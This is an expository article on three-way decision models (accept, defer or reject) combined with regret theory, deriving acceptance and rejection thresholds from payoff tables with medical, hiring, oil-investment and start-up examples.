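# Three-way decisions under regret theory: when to accept, defer or reject

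## Three actions, two states and the idea of regret

A three-way decision is a rule for accepting, rejecting or deferring each case. Loan officers handle applications this way, and journal editors do the same with manuscripts. The rule is usually to accept cases that have a high probability of being good, reject those with a low probability and defer those in between. Regret theory, which dates from 1982, is an account of choice under uncertainty in which people value an outcome partly by comparing it with what they would have had if they had chosen differently. Several groups of researchers have combined the two, but they disagree about how to do so.

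### The doctor's table

A doctor whose patient may have a serious infection can start treatment now, order a further test, or send the patient home. In three-way decisions, treating is called acceptance, testing deferment, and sending the patient home rejection.

The right choice depends on whether the patient has the infection, which the doctor does not know. Decision theorists call this unknown fact the state. In state X the patient has the infection, and in state not-X the patient does not. General accounts of the subject call a case in state X "good", meaning that it is a good candidate for acceptance, which here is treatment. The probability of X is written p.

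Three actions and two states make six combinations. Each has a payoff, which is the gain or loss from taking that action in that state. The figures below are invented and use a scale from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best.

| Action | Infection present (X) | Infection absent (not-X) |
|---|---|---|
| Treat (accept) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Test further (defer) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Send home (reject) | 0.4 | 1.0 |

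An action's shortfall in a state is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff in that state's column of the table. If the infection is present, treating is best, and sending the patient home has a shortfall of 0.5. If the infection is absent, sending the patient home is best, and treating has a shortfall of 0.3. Testing has a shortfall of 0.1 in both states, because it delays treatment if the infection is present and is unnecessary if it is absent.

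Testing is never the best action in hindsight, but it can be the best choice for a doctor who does not know the state, because it avoids both of the large shortfalls. The expected payoff of an action is the sum of its payoffs, each weighted by the probability of its state. At p = 0.5, it is 0.80 for treating, 0.85 for testing and 0.70 for sending the patient home. At p = 0.9, treating has the highest expected payoff, 0.88, and at p = 0.1, sending the patient home has the highest, 0.94.

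Somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9, then, the best action changes from testing to treating, and somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5 it changes from sending home to testing. The upper point is the acceptance threshold, α, and the lower one the rejection threshold, β. Both follow from the six payoffs by a short formula. Together they cut the range of p into three regions:

- acceptance, where p is at least α;
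- deferment, where p lies between β and α;
- rejection, where p is at most β.

Medicine had a similar rule long before anyone wrote about three-way decisions. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two threshold probabilities for a doctor deciding whether to treat. The doctor withholds treatment below the "testing" threshold and treats without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold. Between the two, the doctor tests and uses the result to decide whether to treat. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* explains that the decision maker is indifferent between the two neighbouring options at each threshold.

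Pauker and Kassirer calculated the thresholds from the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment. The table above has no entry for the test's reliability, so whoever supplies the two numbers 0.8 and 0.9 must make them reflect that reliability, the test's risks and the later decision it makes possible.

### From rough sets to acceptance, deferment and rejection

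The three regions have a separate origin in computer science. The Polish computer scientist Zdzisław Pawlak developed rough set theory in the early 1980s to describe classes of objects that the available data cannot pick out exactly. Suppose a hospital records only each patient's temperature band, blood count band and age group. Patients with identical entries are then indiscernible, and any rule based on those entries must treat them alike.

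Pawlak's approach sorts such groups by their overlap with the class of interest, here the patients who turned out to have the infection. A group belongs to the positive region if all its members had the infection, and to the negative region if none did. Mixed groups make up the boundary region.

The share of infected patients in a group also serves as an estimate of p for the next patient with the same entries. The original scheme is strict because it requires p = 1 for the positive region and p = 0 for the negative region. A group of twenty patients with nineteen infections has p = 0.95 and therefore falls in the boundary region, as does a group of twenty with only one infection. Few real data sets divide so cleanly. In 1990, Yiyu Yao and colleagues proposed a probabilistic version that replaced the two extremes with thresholds derived from the costs of decisions.

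That change made the old terms inaccurate. Researchers had called rules from the positive region certain and rules from the boundary region uncertain, but with an acceptance threshold of 0.8, rules from both regions are uncertain. In *Three-Way Decision*, Yao (2009) proposed classifying rules by the actions they lead to. Rules from the positive region support acceptance, rules from the negative region support rejection, and rules from the boundary region lead to a delayed decision, which normally means further investigation. Yao's earlier papers had interpreted only the positive and boundary regions this way. The 2009 paper added rejection and introduced the name "three-way decision".

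Yao works with losses, which differ from the payoffs in the doctor's table only in sign. The notation recurs throughout the field. The first letter, P, B or N, stands for the action (placing a case in the positive, boundary or negative region), and the second, P or N, stands for the state (good or not good). So λ_NP is the loss from rejecting a good case, and λ_PN is the loss from accepting one that is not good. Yao assumes that for a good case, accepting brings no more loss than deferring, and deferring brings less loss than rejecting. For a case that is not good, accepting and rejecting swap places in this order. The doctor's table satisfies both conditions. A further condition keeps the losses from deferring small enough that deferring is sometimes the best choice.

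The thresholds can also be read as tolerances for error. If the probabilities are right, a doctor who treats only when p is at least α will treat needlessly in at most a share 1 − α of the treated cases, and at most a share β of the patients sent home will have the infection. A person could therefore choose α and β directly, without specifying the losses. Yao advises against this because people usually find it easier to judge costs, benefits and risks than abstract probabilities, especially when the costs translate into money. The advice matters for what follows because regret enters most of the models through the losses and changes α and β only as a result.

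The idea has since spread beyond rough sets. Yao's *A Theory of Three-way Decisions* describes a general framework for dividing a whole into three parts and then finding a good strategy for each. Rough sets are one of several ways to make the division. Under this looser definition, a method can count as a three-way decision without a table of six payoffs, as long as it produces three regions and someone acts on them differently.

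### Regret and rejoicing

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, assumes that the value of an outcome does not depend on the outcomes the person passed up. In the doctor's table, for example, sending an infected patient home is worth 0.4, and it would still be worth 0.4 if the doctor had no other option.

Bell (1982), in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, questioned this assumption for choices about money. People were known to depart from expected utility in such choices, and the common explanation was that consistency required too much calculation. Bell suggested that the problem might lie in how the outcomes were described. A person who learns afterwards that another option would have turned out better may feel regret on top of the financial loss, and someone who expects this may give up some money to avoid it. This trade-off produces some of the behaviour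 that had looked paradoxical. Bell also suggested that a theory that includes regret might be a more convincing guide for advising decision makers, which would make regret a legitimate concern and not just a bias to correct.

Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published the same basic idea independently in the same year. In its simplest form, their theory and Bell's give an outcome the value

V = u + R(u − u′)

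where u is the utility of the outcome itself and u′ is the utility of the forgone outcome, the one that the other option would have produced in the same state. R is the regret-rejoicing function. It is zero when the two utilities are equal. When the person has done better than the other option would have done, R is positive and raises the value of the outcome, which is rejoicing. When the person has done worse, R is negative, which is regret.

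Bell, Loomes and Sugden left the exact shape of R open. Models of three-way decisions usually take

R(x) = 1 − exp(−δx)

where δ is a positive number, the person's regret aversion. With δ = 3, a difference of 0.5 in the person's favour gives R(0.5) = 1 − exp(−1.5), or about 0.78. The same difference in the other direction gives R(−0.5) = 1 − exp(1.5), or about −3.48. Regret therefore outweighs the rejoicing from an equal difference by more than four to one. The imbalance grows with the size of the difference:

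| Difference x | Rejoicing R(x) | Regret R(−x) | Ratio of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.26 | −0.35 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | −1.46 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | −3.48 | 4.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.95 | −19.09 | 20.1 |

The ratio in the last column is exactly exp(δx). Rejoicing can never exceed 1, while regret has no limit.

For small differences, R(x) is close to δx, so δ controls how much regret counts relative to plain utility as well as how sharply large regrets outgrow small ones. R therefore cannot describe someone for whom regret matters a good deal but grows only in proportion to the difference. The function also depends on the scale of the payoffs. If the doctor's figures ran from 0 to 100, rejoicing still could not exceed 1 and would be small beside them, and no choice of δ would restore the original balance.

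To see how regret can change a decision, suppose that the laboratory is closed and the doctor can only treat the patient or send them home. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* uses this set-up, with two actions and four outcomes, for treatment decisions. If p is 0.35 and we ignore regret, the expected payoff is 0.77 for treating and 0.79 for sending home, so the doctor sends the patient home.

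With regret included at δ = 3, treating is worth 0.9 + 0.78 = 1.68 if the infection is present, and sending the patient home is worth 0.4 − 3.48 = −3.08. If the infection is absent, treating is worth 0.7 − 1.46 = −0.76 and sending the patient home is worth 1.0 + 0.59 = 1.59. Weighted by the probabilities, treating comes to about 0.09 and sending the patient home to about −0.04, so the doctor now treats. The probability at which the two actions are equally good has fallen from 0.375 to about 0.33.

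Regret changes the choice here because it increases a large difference between the actions by a greater proportion than a small one. The fact that regret is larger than rejoicing is not quite the reason, since in each state one action brings regret, the other brings the matching rejoicing, and both add to the gap between them. With the infection present, treating leads by 0.5 + 0.78 + 3.48 = 4.76. With the infection absent, sending home leads by 0.3 + 0.59 + 1.46 = 2.35. The first lead was 1.7 times the second before regret was included and is now twice the second. If the two differences had been equal, regret would not have changed the choice, whatever the value of δ.

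According to *The threshold model revisited*, clinicians have made little use of the original threshold model because its thresholds look implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. One possible reason for this gap is that people often violate expected utility theory, so medical researchers based later versions of the model on regret instead. The gap is weak evidence for regret in particular, though, since other departures from expected utility could also produce it.

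The word "regret" also has an older use in decision theory, in Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule. The rule selects the action whose largest shortfall in any state is smallest. In the doctor's full table that action is testing, whose largest shortfall is 0.1, compared with 0.3 for treating and 0.5 for sending the patient home. Because the rule uses no probabilities, it selects testing however likely the infection is.

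### Compared with what?

While the laboratory was closed, there was only one forgone outcome, so u′ could refer only to that. Once the test is available again, a doctor who sent an infected patient home could compare the result, 0.4, with the 0.9 from treating or the 0.8 from testing. If the waiting room is full and only one bed is free, the doctor could also compare it with the outcome for a different patient who might have had the bed. Adding regret to a three-way decision therefore requires first specifying whether regret compares an outcome with that of another action on the same case or with that of another case.

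Models that compare actions can measure each action against the best one in each state, as John Quiggin proposed in 1994 for choices among many options, or compare actions two at a time, as in the original theory. Some models that compare cases, which this literature calls alternatives, use the comparisons to construct the losses for accepting, deferring and rejecting each alternative. Others use the comparisons to score and rank the alternatives, then divide the ranking into three regions.

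## The expected-loss view: thresholds from six payoffs

In Yao's model, each combination of an action and a state has one fixed loss, which does not depend on the outcomes of the other actions. The best action has the smallest expected loss. The model has no separate term for regret, and its defenders can argue that it does not need one. The model also matters to people who reject that argument, because many regret models keep its two threshold formulas.

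An employer sorting job applicants is a simpler example than the doctor. In the invented payoffs below, hiring a good applicant or rejecting a poor one is worth 1, while hiring a poor applicant or rejecting a good one is worth 0. A further interview is worth 0.8 for either kind of applicant, since it takes time but usually leads to the right choice. How to estimate a value like 0.8 is a separate problem.

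| Action | Good applicant (X) | Poor applicant (not-X) |
|---|---|---|
| Hire (accept) | 1 | 0 |
| Interview again (defer) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Turn away (reject) | 0 | 1 |

The expected payoff is p for hiring, 0.8 for another interview and 1 − p for rejecting the applicant. Hiring is at least as good as another interview when p is 0.8 or more, and rejecting the applicant is at least as good when p is 0.2 or less. So α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. The general formulas come from the same two comparisons for any six payoffs.

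### Deriving the two thresholds

In Yao's notation, the expected losses are

- accepting: λ_PP p + λ_PN (1 − p)
- deferring: λ_BP p + λ_BN (1 − p)
- rejecting: λ_NP p + λ_NN (1 − p)

The ordering assumptions are λ_PP ≤ λ_BP < λ_NP for a good case and λ_NN ≤ λ_BN < λ_PN for a case that is not good.

Accepting is at least as good as deferring when

λ_PP p + λ_PN (1 − p) ≤ λ_BP p + λ_BN (1 − p).

Collecting the terms in 1 − p on the left and the terms in p on the right gives

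(λ_PN − λ_BN)(1 − p) ≤ (λ_BP − λ_PP) p.

On the left is the extra loss from accepting a case that turns out not to be good, times the probability of that state. On the right is the extra loss from deferring a case that turns out to be good, times its probability. Multiplying out the left side and moving everything with a p to the right gives

λ_PN − λ_BN ≤ p [(λ_PN − λ_BN) + (λ_BP − λ_PP)].

The ordering assumptions make the square bracket positive, so we can divide by it without reversing the inequality. The result is p ≥ α, where

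α = (λ_PN − λ_BN) / [(λ_PN − λ_BN) + (λ_BP − λ_PP)].

Rejecting is at least as good as deferring when λ_NP p + λ_NN (1 − p) ≤ λ_BP p + λ_BN (1 − p). This rearranges to (λ_NP − λ_BP) p ≤ (λ_BN − λ_NN)(1 − p), and then to p ≤ β, where

β = (λ_BN − λ_NN) / [(λ_BN − λ_NN) + (λ_NP − λ_BP)].

Only four differences appear in the two formulas, and it helps to give them single letters.

| Letter | Difference | Extra loss from | Employer's value |
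|---|---|---|---|
| a | λ_PN − λ_BN | accepting instead of deferring, case not good | 0.8 |
| b | λ_BP − λ_PP | deferring instead of accepting, case good | 0.2 |
| c | λ_BN − λ_NN | deferring instead of rejecting, case not good | 0.2 |
| d | λ_NP − λ_BP | rejecting instead of deferring, case good | 0.8 |

In these letters, α = a/(a + b) and β = c/(c + d). The odds form is simpler, with α/(1 − α) = a/b and β/(1 − β) = c/d. Compared with holding another interview, the employer loses 0.8 by hiring a poor applicant and gains 0.2 by hiring a good one, so hiring makes sense only if the odds that the applicant is good are at least four to one.

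A larger loss from wrong acceptance raises a, and with it α, but does not change β. If hiring a poor applicant had a payoff of −1 instead of 0, α would rise to 0.9 and β would stay at 0.2. A larger loss from wrong rejection lowers β without changing α. A larger loss from deferring, in either state, lowers α and raises β, so the deferment region shrinks from both ends.

### When deferment disappears

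Neither formula compares accepting directly with rejecting. That comparison gives a third threshold,

γ = (λ_PN − λ_NN) / [(λ_PN − λ_NN) + (λ_NP − λ_PP)],

which is (a + c)/(a + b + c + d) in the letters above. Accepting is at least as good as rejecting when p ≥ γ. Strictly, then, a case qualifies for acceptance only if p is at least α and at least γ, and for rejection only if p is at most β and at most γ.

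Yao's *Decision-Theoretic Rough Set Models* (2007) gives the condition under which γ drops out. The odds at α are a/b and the odds at β are c/d, so α is greater than β exactly when ad > bc, or in full

(λ_PN − λ_BN)(λ_NP − λ_BP) > (λ_BP − λ_PP)(λ_BN − λ_NN).

The odds at γ are (a + c)/(b + d), and a fraction formed by adding two numerators and two denominators lies between the original fractions. So if α is greater than β, γ lies between them. Any p above α is then also above γ, and any p below β is also below γ, so the rule needs only the thresholds α and β. The employer's table meets this condition because ad = 0.64 is well above bc = 0.04.

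If ad is less than bc, the same argument reverses the order to α < γ < β. Chen and Zou (2022) explain in *Three-Way Decision Models Based on Ideal Relations in Multi-Attribute Decision-Making* that the rule then has only two regions, acceptance when p is at least γ and rejection otherwise.

Suppose another interview is worth s in both states. The formulas then give α = s and β = 1 − s, while γ stays at 0.5. At s = 0.5 all three thresholds equal 0.5, and deferring matches the best alternative only at p = 0.5. At s = 0.4, α is 0.4 and β is 0.6. An employer who still accepted whenever p was at least α would hire an applicant with p = 0.45, for an expected payoff of 0.45, although rejecting the applicant would give 0.55. Software that computes α and β therefore has to check their order before using them.

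The ordering assumptions alone do not prevent this. If the test's payoffs in the doctor's table fall from 0.8 and 0.9 to 0.6 and 0.8, testing still ranks between the other two actions in each state. But ad is now 0.02 and bc is 0.06, so testing is never the best choice. The doctor has a single threshold at 0.375, as when the laboratory was closed.

### The case for minimising expected loss

Yao takes the rule from Bayesian decision theory, which justifies it by its long-run average loss. A decision rule assigns an action to every description of a case. Its overall risk is the sum of the expected losses of these actions, each multiplied by the probability of its description. Choosing the action with the smallest expected loss for every description minimizes this sum. If the losses and probabilities are right, no other thresholds give a lower average loss.

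If the applicants' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, thresholds of 0.8 and 0.2 give the employer an average payoff of 0.84 per applicant. Raising α to 0.9 lowers the average to 0.835, and also lowering β to 0.1 reduces it to 0.83. The expected-loss view thus shows that the wider thresholds lose 0.01 per applicant, and anyone who recommends them because of regret has to say what the employer gets in return. The loss is small because the two neighbouring actions are almost equally good near a threshold, so a modest concern about regret could justify accepting it.

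A second argument builds on Yao's advice to specify losses instead of thresholds. In the rival variable precision rough set model, users supply the thresholds themselves, and Yao observes that many researchers, lacking a systematic method, set them by trial and error. His model also reproduces the older schemes as special cases, each with its own losses. In the table below, correct decisions have zero loss and deferring has the same loss in both states.

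| Wrong acceptance | Wrong rejection | Deferring | α | β | Resulting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Pawlak's original rough sets |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Simple majority |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Symmetric variable precision |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | Asymmetric variable precision |

Pawlak's demand for certainty before acceptance is the right policy, but only if deferring incurs no loss. The thresholds 1 and 0 alone do not reveal this condition.

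The model also separates beliefs from values. The probability p describes the case, the losses describe what matters to the decision maker, and either can change without the other. Machine-learning researchers make the same separation for ordinary classifiers. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, recommends using the classifier's probability estimates to predict the class with the lowest expected cost.

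*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies this view to robots that take their instructions through a language model. The system uses a loss matrix with no regret term to decide whether to execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. The loss is 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 2 for asking about an unsafe one, 1 for asking about a clear one and 4 for refusing a clear one. If an instruction is either clear or unsafe, Yao's formulas give thresholds of 18/19 and 2/5 for the probability that it is clear. If it is either clear or ambiguous, asking has a lower loss than refusing in both states, so refusing is never best and β is undefined. The system's mean loss on written household instructions was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for three more direct ways of using the same language models, and it executed none of 142 unsafe test instructions. The comparison measures losses with the same matrix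 that the system uses to choose its actions, so it cannot show whether the matrix omits something that matters, such as regret.

Defenders of the expected-loss view answer that worry by pointing out that each cell of the table already fixes what the decision maker did and what the state was, and therefore what they missed. An employer who would bitterly regret losing a good applicant can enter a larger loss for that cell, and the formulas work as before. This reply is correct, but in practice someone has to decide how much to add to each of the six losses, and people who do this by feel may be inconsistent. A regret function offers a systematic way to set these amounts.

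### Gains, losses and a complete account

To rewrite the formulas for payoffs, let u stand for a gain, with the same subscripts, and replace each λ with −u. Every difference then changes direction:

α = (u_BN − u_PN) / [(u_BN − u_PN) + (u_PP − u_BP)]

β = (u_NN − u_BN) / [(u_NN − u_BN) + (u_BP − u_NP)]

For the doctor's table, α = 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or about 0.67, and β = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2.

Maximising gains and minimising losses are equivalent only if both accounts include everything. Liu, Yao and Li (2011), in *Three-way Investment Decisions with Decision-theoretic Rough Sets*, studied oil exploration and split each payoff into a revenue and a cost. The figures for one of their eight types of oilfield, in millions of US dollars, are:

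| Action | Oil present: revenue − cost | No oil: revenue − cost |
|---|---|---|
| Invest (accept) | 10 − 2 = 8 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Analyse further (defer) | 8 − 3 = 5 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Do not invest (reject) | 0 − 5 = −5 | 2 − 0 = 2 |

The revenues in the last column come from other projects that the company could pursue instead. The net figures give an α of 0.4 and a β of about 0.17, so a company that puts the chance of oil at 0.35 should analyse further. With revenues alone, α would be 0.33 and the company would invest. With costs alone, α would be 0.5 and β would be 0.33, so the company would still analyse further, but 0.35 would be only just above the threshold for rejection. For another type of field in the same study, α is about 0.65 and β about 0.62, so a company that puts the chance of oil at 0.35 should not invest.

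### Changes that leave the thresholds alone

Adding a constant k to all three payoffs in state X does not change the thresholds. It raises the expected payoff of each action by kp, so the gap between any two actions stays the same at every p, and so does the best action. In the threshold formulas, k cancels because every difference is between two payoffs in the same state. The same holds for a constant added to all three payoffs in state not-X, which need not equal k.

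This result settles an apparent disagreement about how to measure payoffs. Jia and Liu introduced relative loss functions in *A novel three-way decision model under multiple-criteria environment* (2020). As Chen and Zou describe them, these functions subtract the loss of the correct action from every loss in the same state. Under Yao's ordering assumptions the correct action is also the best one, so a relative loss equals the shortfall. Zheng, Li and Liao, in *Decision self-information based on parameterized fuzzy β neighborhood* (2022), use relative utilities, which measure how much each action gains over the worst action in the same state. Apart from the change of sign between gains and losses, both methods only add or subtract a constant within each state. Applied to the doctor's table, they give the following figures, with the value in X before the slash and the value in not-X after it.

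| Action | Payoff | Relative loss | Relative utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.9 / 0.7 | 0 / 0.3 | 0.5 / 0 |
| Test further | 0.8 / 0.9 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.4 / 0.2 |
| Send home | 0.4 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 0.3 |

All three columns give α ≈ 0.67 and β = 0.2. In the relative forms, two of the six entries are always zero, so a user needs to supply only four numbers. *Probabilistic model criteria with decision-theoretic rough sets* (2011) goes further and uses the differences between losses instead of the losses themselves. Its criteria generate ten types of rough set model, some with two regions and some with three.

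The constant has to be the same for all three actions in a state, because adding a constant to both payoffs of a single action changes the decision. If the employer's further interview were worth 0.85 in both states instead of 0.8, the thresholds would move apart to 0.85 and 0.15.

Multiplying all six payoffs by the same positive number m also leaves the thresholds unchanged. Each of the four differences becomes m times as large, and m cancels from the top and bottom of both fractions. The employer could score outcomes from 0 to 100, or convert them into any currency, and still hire at 0.8. In models that use the exponential function R, rescaling the payoffs can change the thresholds.

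### Regret in proportion to the shortfall

Suppose the employer's regret is k times the shortfall. An action with shortfall x then has a total loss of x + kx = (1 + k)x. Switching from payoffs to shortfalls does not change the thresholds, and neither does multiplying every shortfall by 1 + k. Regret proportional to the shortfall therefore does not affect the decision, however strong it is.

With k = 2, for instance, the loss from either mistake rises from 1 to 3 and the loss from a further interview from 0.2 to 0.6. The acceptance threshold is still (3 − 0.6)/[(3 − 0.6) + 0.6] = 0.8 and β is still 0.2, so the employer has no reason to act differently.

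Measuring regret against a payoff other than the best one also leaves the thresholds unchanged. Let r be any reference payoff that depends only on the state, such as the worst or the average of the three payoffs. An action that pays u has regret k(r − u), so its value after regret is u − k(r − u) = (1 + k)u − kr. The term kr is the same for all three actions in a given state, and the factor 1 + k is the same for every action and state, so neither changes the thresholds. Two models with the same payoffs but different reference points of this kind therefore have the same thresholds if both use proportional regret.

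All this assumes that k is the same in both states. It may not be, because someone might regret a missed opportunity more than a bad hire that causes an equally large loss. If regret doubles every shortfall when the applicant is good and adds nothing when the applicant is poor, b and d double while a and c stay the same. This halves the odds at both thresholds, lowering α to 0.67 and β to 0.11, and makes the employer more willing to hire. But this is a judgement that one kind of mistake matters more than another, and Yao's losses can express it without a theory of regret.

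The oilfield table contains an example of such one-sided charging. For a field that has oil, Liu and colleagues count costs of 3 for further analysis and 5 for not investing. They describe both as opportunity costs of hesitating or staying out, though they never mention regret. Without these charges, further analysis would earn 8, the same as investing, and α would be 1 instead of 0.4.

If regret follows the same rule in both states, only a non-linear rule can move a threshold. Let f(x) be the total loss, regret included, from a shortfall of x, with f(0) = 0. The employer's formulas become

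α = 1 − f(0.2)/f(1) and β = f(0.2)/f(1).

The thresholds stay at 0.8 and 0.2 only if f(0.2) is a fifth of f(1). Squaring the shortfalls makes f(0.2) a twenty-fifth of f(1). Large shortfalls then count for disproportionately more, so the thresholds move apart to 0.96 and 0.04. Taking square roots instead moves them closer together, to about 0.55 and 0.45. When no further interview is possible, the cut between hiring and turning away stays at 0.5 for any f, because the two mistakes have the same shortfall.

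## Regret between actions: comparison with the best action in each state

Squaring the employer's shortfalls moved the thresholds apart, but the expected-loss view gives no reason to square them. Regret theory supplies a specific non-linear rule. In the version closest to the original theory, the decision maker compares the outcome of the chosen action with that of the best action in the state that occurred, and feels more regret the larger the gap. An employer regrets not hiring a good applicant much more after turning them away than after holding another interview.

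### Why only the best action counts

With three actions available, an employer who rejected a good applicant could compare the result with the value of hiring (1), the value of another interview (0.8), or the average of the two.

Quiggin's 1994 argument for measuring regret only against the best option in each state assumes that statewise dominated options should be irrelevant, as Gollier (2016) explains in *Aversion to risk of regret and preference for positively skewed risks*. An option is statewise dominated if some other option pays more in every state. Adding such an option to the list should not change the choice among the rest. Otherwise, whoever draws up the list could steer the decision by adding options that nobody would pick.

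This assumption rules out most other comparisons. Adding a dominated option can lower the worst payoff in a state and change the average payoff and the number of payoffs, but it can never change the highest payoff. If regret is non-linear and depends on any payoff below the highest, a suitable dominated option can therefore change which action is chosen when the decision is close.

Gulko and Leung (2015), in *Maximin Safety*, give the example of someone choosing between one ten-dollar lottery ticket and two five-dollar tickets. Adding the option of burning the ten dollars should make no difference to the choice. They also show that such an option can change the choice when actions are compared with the worst one instead of the best. A travel camera is worth 4 to its owner on safari and 4 at the World Cup, and a sports camera is worth 2 and 6. Each falls short of the best option by at most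 2 in either place, so a buyer who uses Savage's minimax regret rule is indifferent. Adding an obsolete camera worth 3 in both places doesn't change those shortfalls. But a buyer who wants to stay as far as possible above the worst option now prefers the travel camera, because it beats the worst by at least 1 in both places.

Real buyers may behave more like the second one. In one experiment Gulko and Leung describe, 36% of 106 people chose a good pen over six dollars. When the experimenters also offered an inferior pen to 115 other people, 46% chose the good pen and 2% the inferior one. With groups of this size, a ten-point difference could easily be chance, but Gulko and Leung cite similar findings for cameras, health plans and political candidates. Quiggin's assumption is easier to defend as advice than as a description of what people do.

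### From regret to thresholds

Let m be the best payoff in a state, u the payoff of the chosen action, and x = m − u its shortfall. Putting m in place of u′ in the original formula gives

V = u + R(u − m)

= (m − x) + 1 − exp(δx)

= m − [x + exp(δx) − 1].

The expression in square brackets is the regret-adjusted shortfall, f(x). Since m is the same for all three actions in a given state, it cancels from every comparison between them, and f(x) can replace the loss in Yao's formulas.

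This comparison leaves no room for rejoicing, because no action does better in a state than the best action there, and R(0) = 0. Gollier notes that people are thought to focus more on regret than on rejoicing. Removing rejoicing has a small effect even with two actions. When the laboratory was closed, the doctor's threshold for treating was about 0.33 at δ = 3, and without rejoicing it is about 0.31. A different choice of R could bring it back to 0.33, so we cannot tell from choices between two actions whether a person rejoices.

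The table shows how f grows.

| Shortfall x | f(x) at δ = 1 | f(x)/x | f(x) at δ = 3 | f(x)/x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 2.1 | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 2.1 | 1.02 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 2.3 | 3.98 | 8.0 |
| 1.0 | 2.72 | 2.7 | 20.09 | 20.1 |

Regret is nearly proportional to the shortfall when the shortfall is small, so f(x)/x is nearly constant and regret hardly changes the thresholds. The ratio rises steeply for large shortfalls, especially at δ = 3.

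The letters a, b, c and d from the expected-loss formulas also stand for the shortfalls if accepting is best in state X and rejecting is best in state not-X.

| Action | Shortfall in X | Shortfall in not-X |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | a + c |
| Defer | b | c |
| Reject | b + d | 0 |

Accepting is at least as good as deferring when

f(a + c)(1 − p) ≤ f(b) p + f(c)(1 − p).

Moving the last term to the left gives [f(a + c) − f(c)](1 − p) ≤ f(b) p, which has the same form as the inequality in Yao's derivation. So accepting is at least as good when p ≥ α, where

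α = [f(a + c) − f(c)] / [f(a + c) − f(c) + f(b)].

Rejecting is at least as good as deferring when f(b + d) p ≤ f(b) p + f(c)(1 − p), which means p ≤ β, where

β = f(c) / [f(c) + f(b + d) − f(b)].

At δ = 0 there is no regret, f(x) is simply x, and both formulas return to Yao's.

For the employer, the shortfall is 0.2 for another interview in either state and 1 for either mistake. At δ = 1, β is 0.421/2.718, or about 0.155, and α is about 0.845. The doctor's thresholds move in the same directions.

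| Deferment range | No regret | δ = 1 | δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.155 to 0.845 | 0.05 to 0.95 |
| Doctor | 0.20 to 0.67 | 0.18 to 0.68 | 0.11 to 0.74 |

Judged by expected loss, the employer does worse by moving the thresholds away from 0.2 and 0.8, but makes fewer hiring mistakes. If the applicants' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the thresholds for δ = 3 reduce the average payoff from 0.84 to about 0.82 and raise the share of applicants who get another interview from 60% to 90%. The share whom the employer wrongly hires or wrongly turns away falls from 4% to about 0.3%. At δ = 1 the average payoff falls by only 0.002.

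### Small certain regrets and large possible ones

An applicant with p = 0.8 shows why regret favours deferring here. Hiring has a one-in-five chance of a shortfall of 1, and another interview has a certain shortfall of 0.2. The expected shortfall is 0.2 either way, so an employer without regret is indifferent. At δ = 1, however, the expected value of f is 0.54 for hiring and 0.42 for another interview. This is because f is convex, so each additional unit of shortfall adds more to f than the one before. A chance of a large shortfall therefore gives a higher expected value of f than a certain small shortfall with the same average.

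Gollier calls this attitude aversion to the risk of regret and illustrates it with a coin toss. A lottery pays 0 on heads and 1 on tails. On one menu, the best available payoffs are 1 on heads and 2 on tails, so a person who chooses the lottery misses out by 1 either way. On another menu, the best payoffs are 2 on heads and 1 on tails, so the person misses out by 2 on heads and by nothing on tails. The lottery's payoffs and the average gap are the same on both menus, but with exponential regret at δ = 1, the average regret is 1.72 on the first menu and 3.19 on the second. Using the exponential R therefore means assuming that people dislike the second menu more. Gollier thinks the psychological literature suggests that they do, but says that much remains to be done to test it.

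Convexity does not guarantee a wider deferment range. The acceptance threshold rises exactly when the average slope of f between c and a + c is greater than its average slope between 0 and b. Because f gets steeper as the shortfall grows, the threshold is certain to rise if b is no larger than a + c. By the same reasoning, the rejection threshold is certain to fall if c is no larger than b + d. So the range widens at both ends whenever the shortfall from deferring in each state is no larger than the shortfall from the wrong decision in the other state. Both the employer's table and the doctor's meet this condition.

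The payoff table for an investor offered a small stake in a start-up may not meet this condition. If the company succeeds, investing now is worth 1, waiting for the next funding round is worth 0.5 because the price will have risen, and declining is worth 0. If the company fails, investing loses a little and waiting loses almost nothing.

| Action | Success (X) | Failure (not-X) |
|---|---|---|
| Invest (accept) | 1 | 0 |
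| Wait (defer) | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Decline (reject) | 0 | 0.11 |

Without regret, the investor waits when the probability of success is between about 0.020 and 0.167. At δ = 3, this range narrows by about a third, to between 0.003 and 0.104, so an investor who would have waited at p = 0.12 now buys the stake. Waiting has a shortfall of 0.5 if the company succeeds, far more than the 0.11 from investing in a company that fails, so convexity now makes waiting less attractive.

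Gollier finds the same attraction to long shots in betting. Someone who declines a one-dollar ticket with one chance in a million of winning a million dollars risks a regret of 999,999 dollars, while someone who buys it can regret at most one dollar. Regret makes the start-up harder to decline and easier to buy, so both of the investor's thresholds fall. The rejection threshold is already close to zero and can fall only a little, so the range between them narrows.

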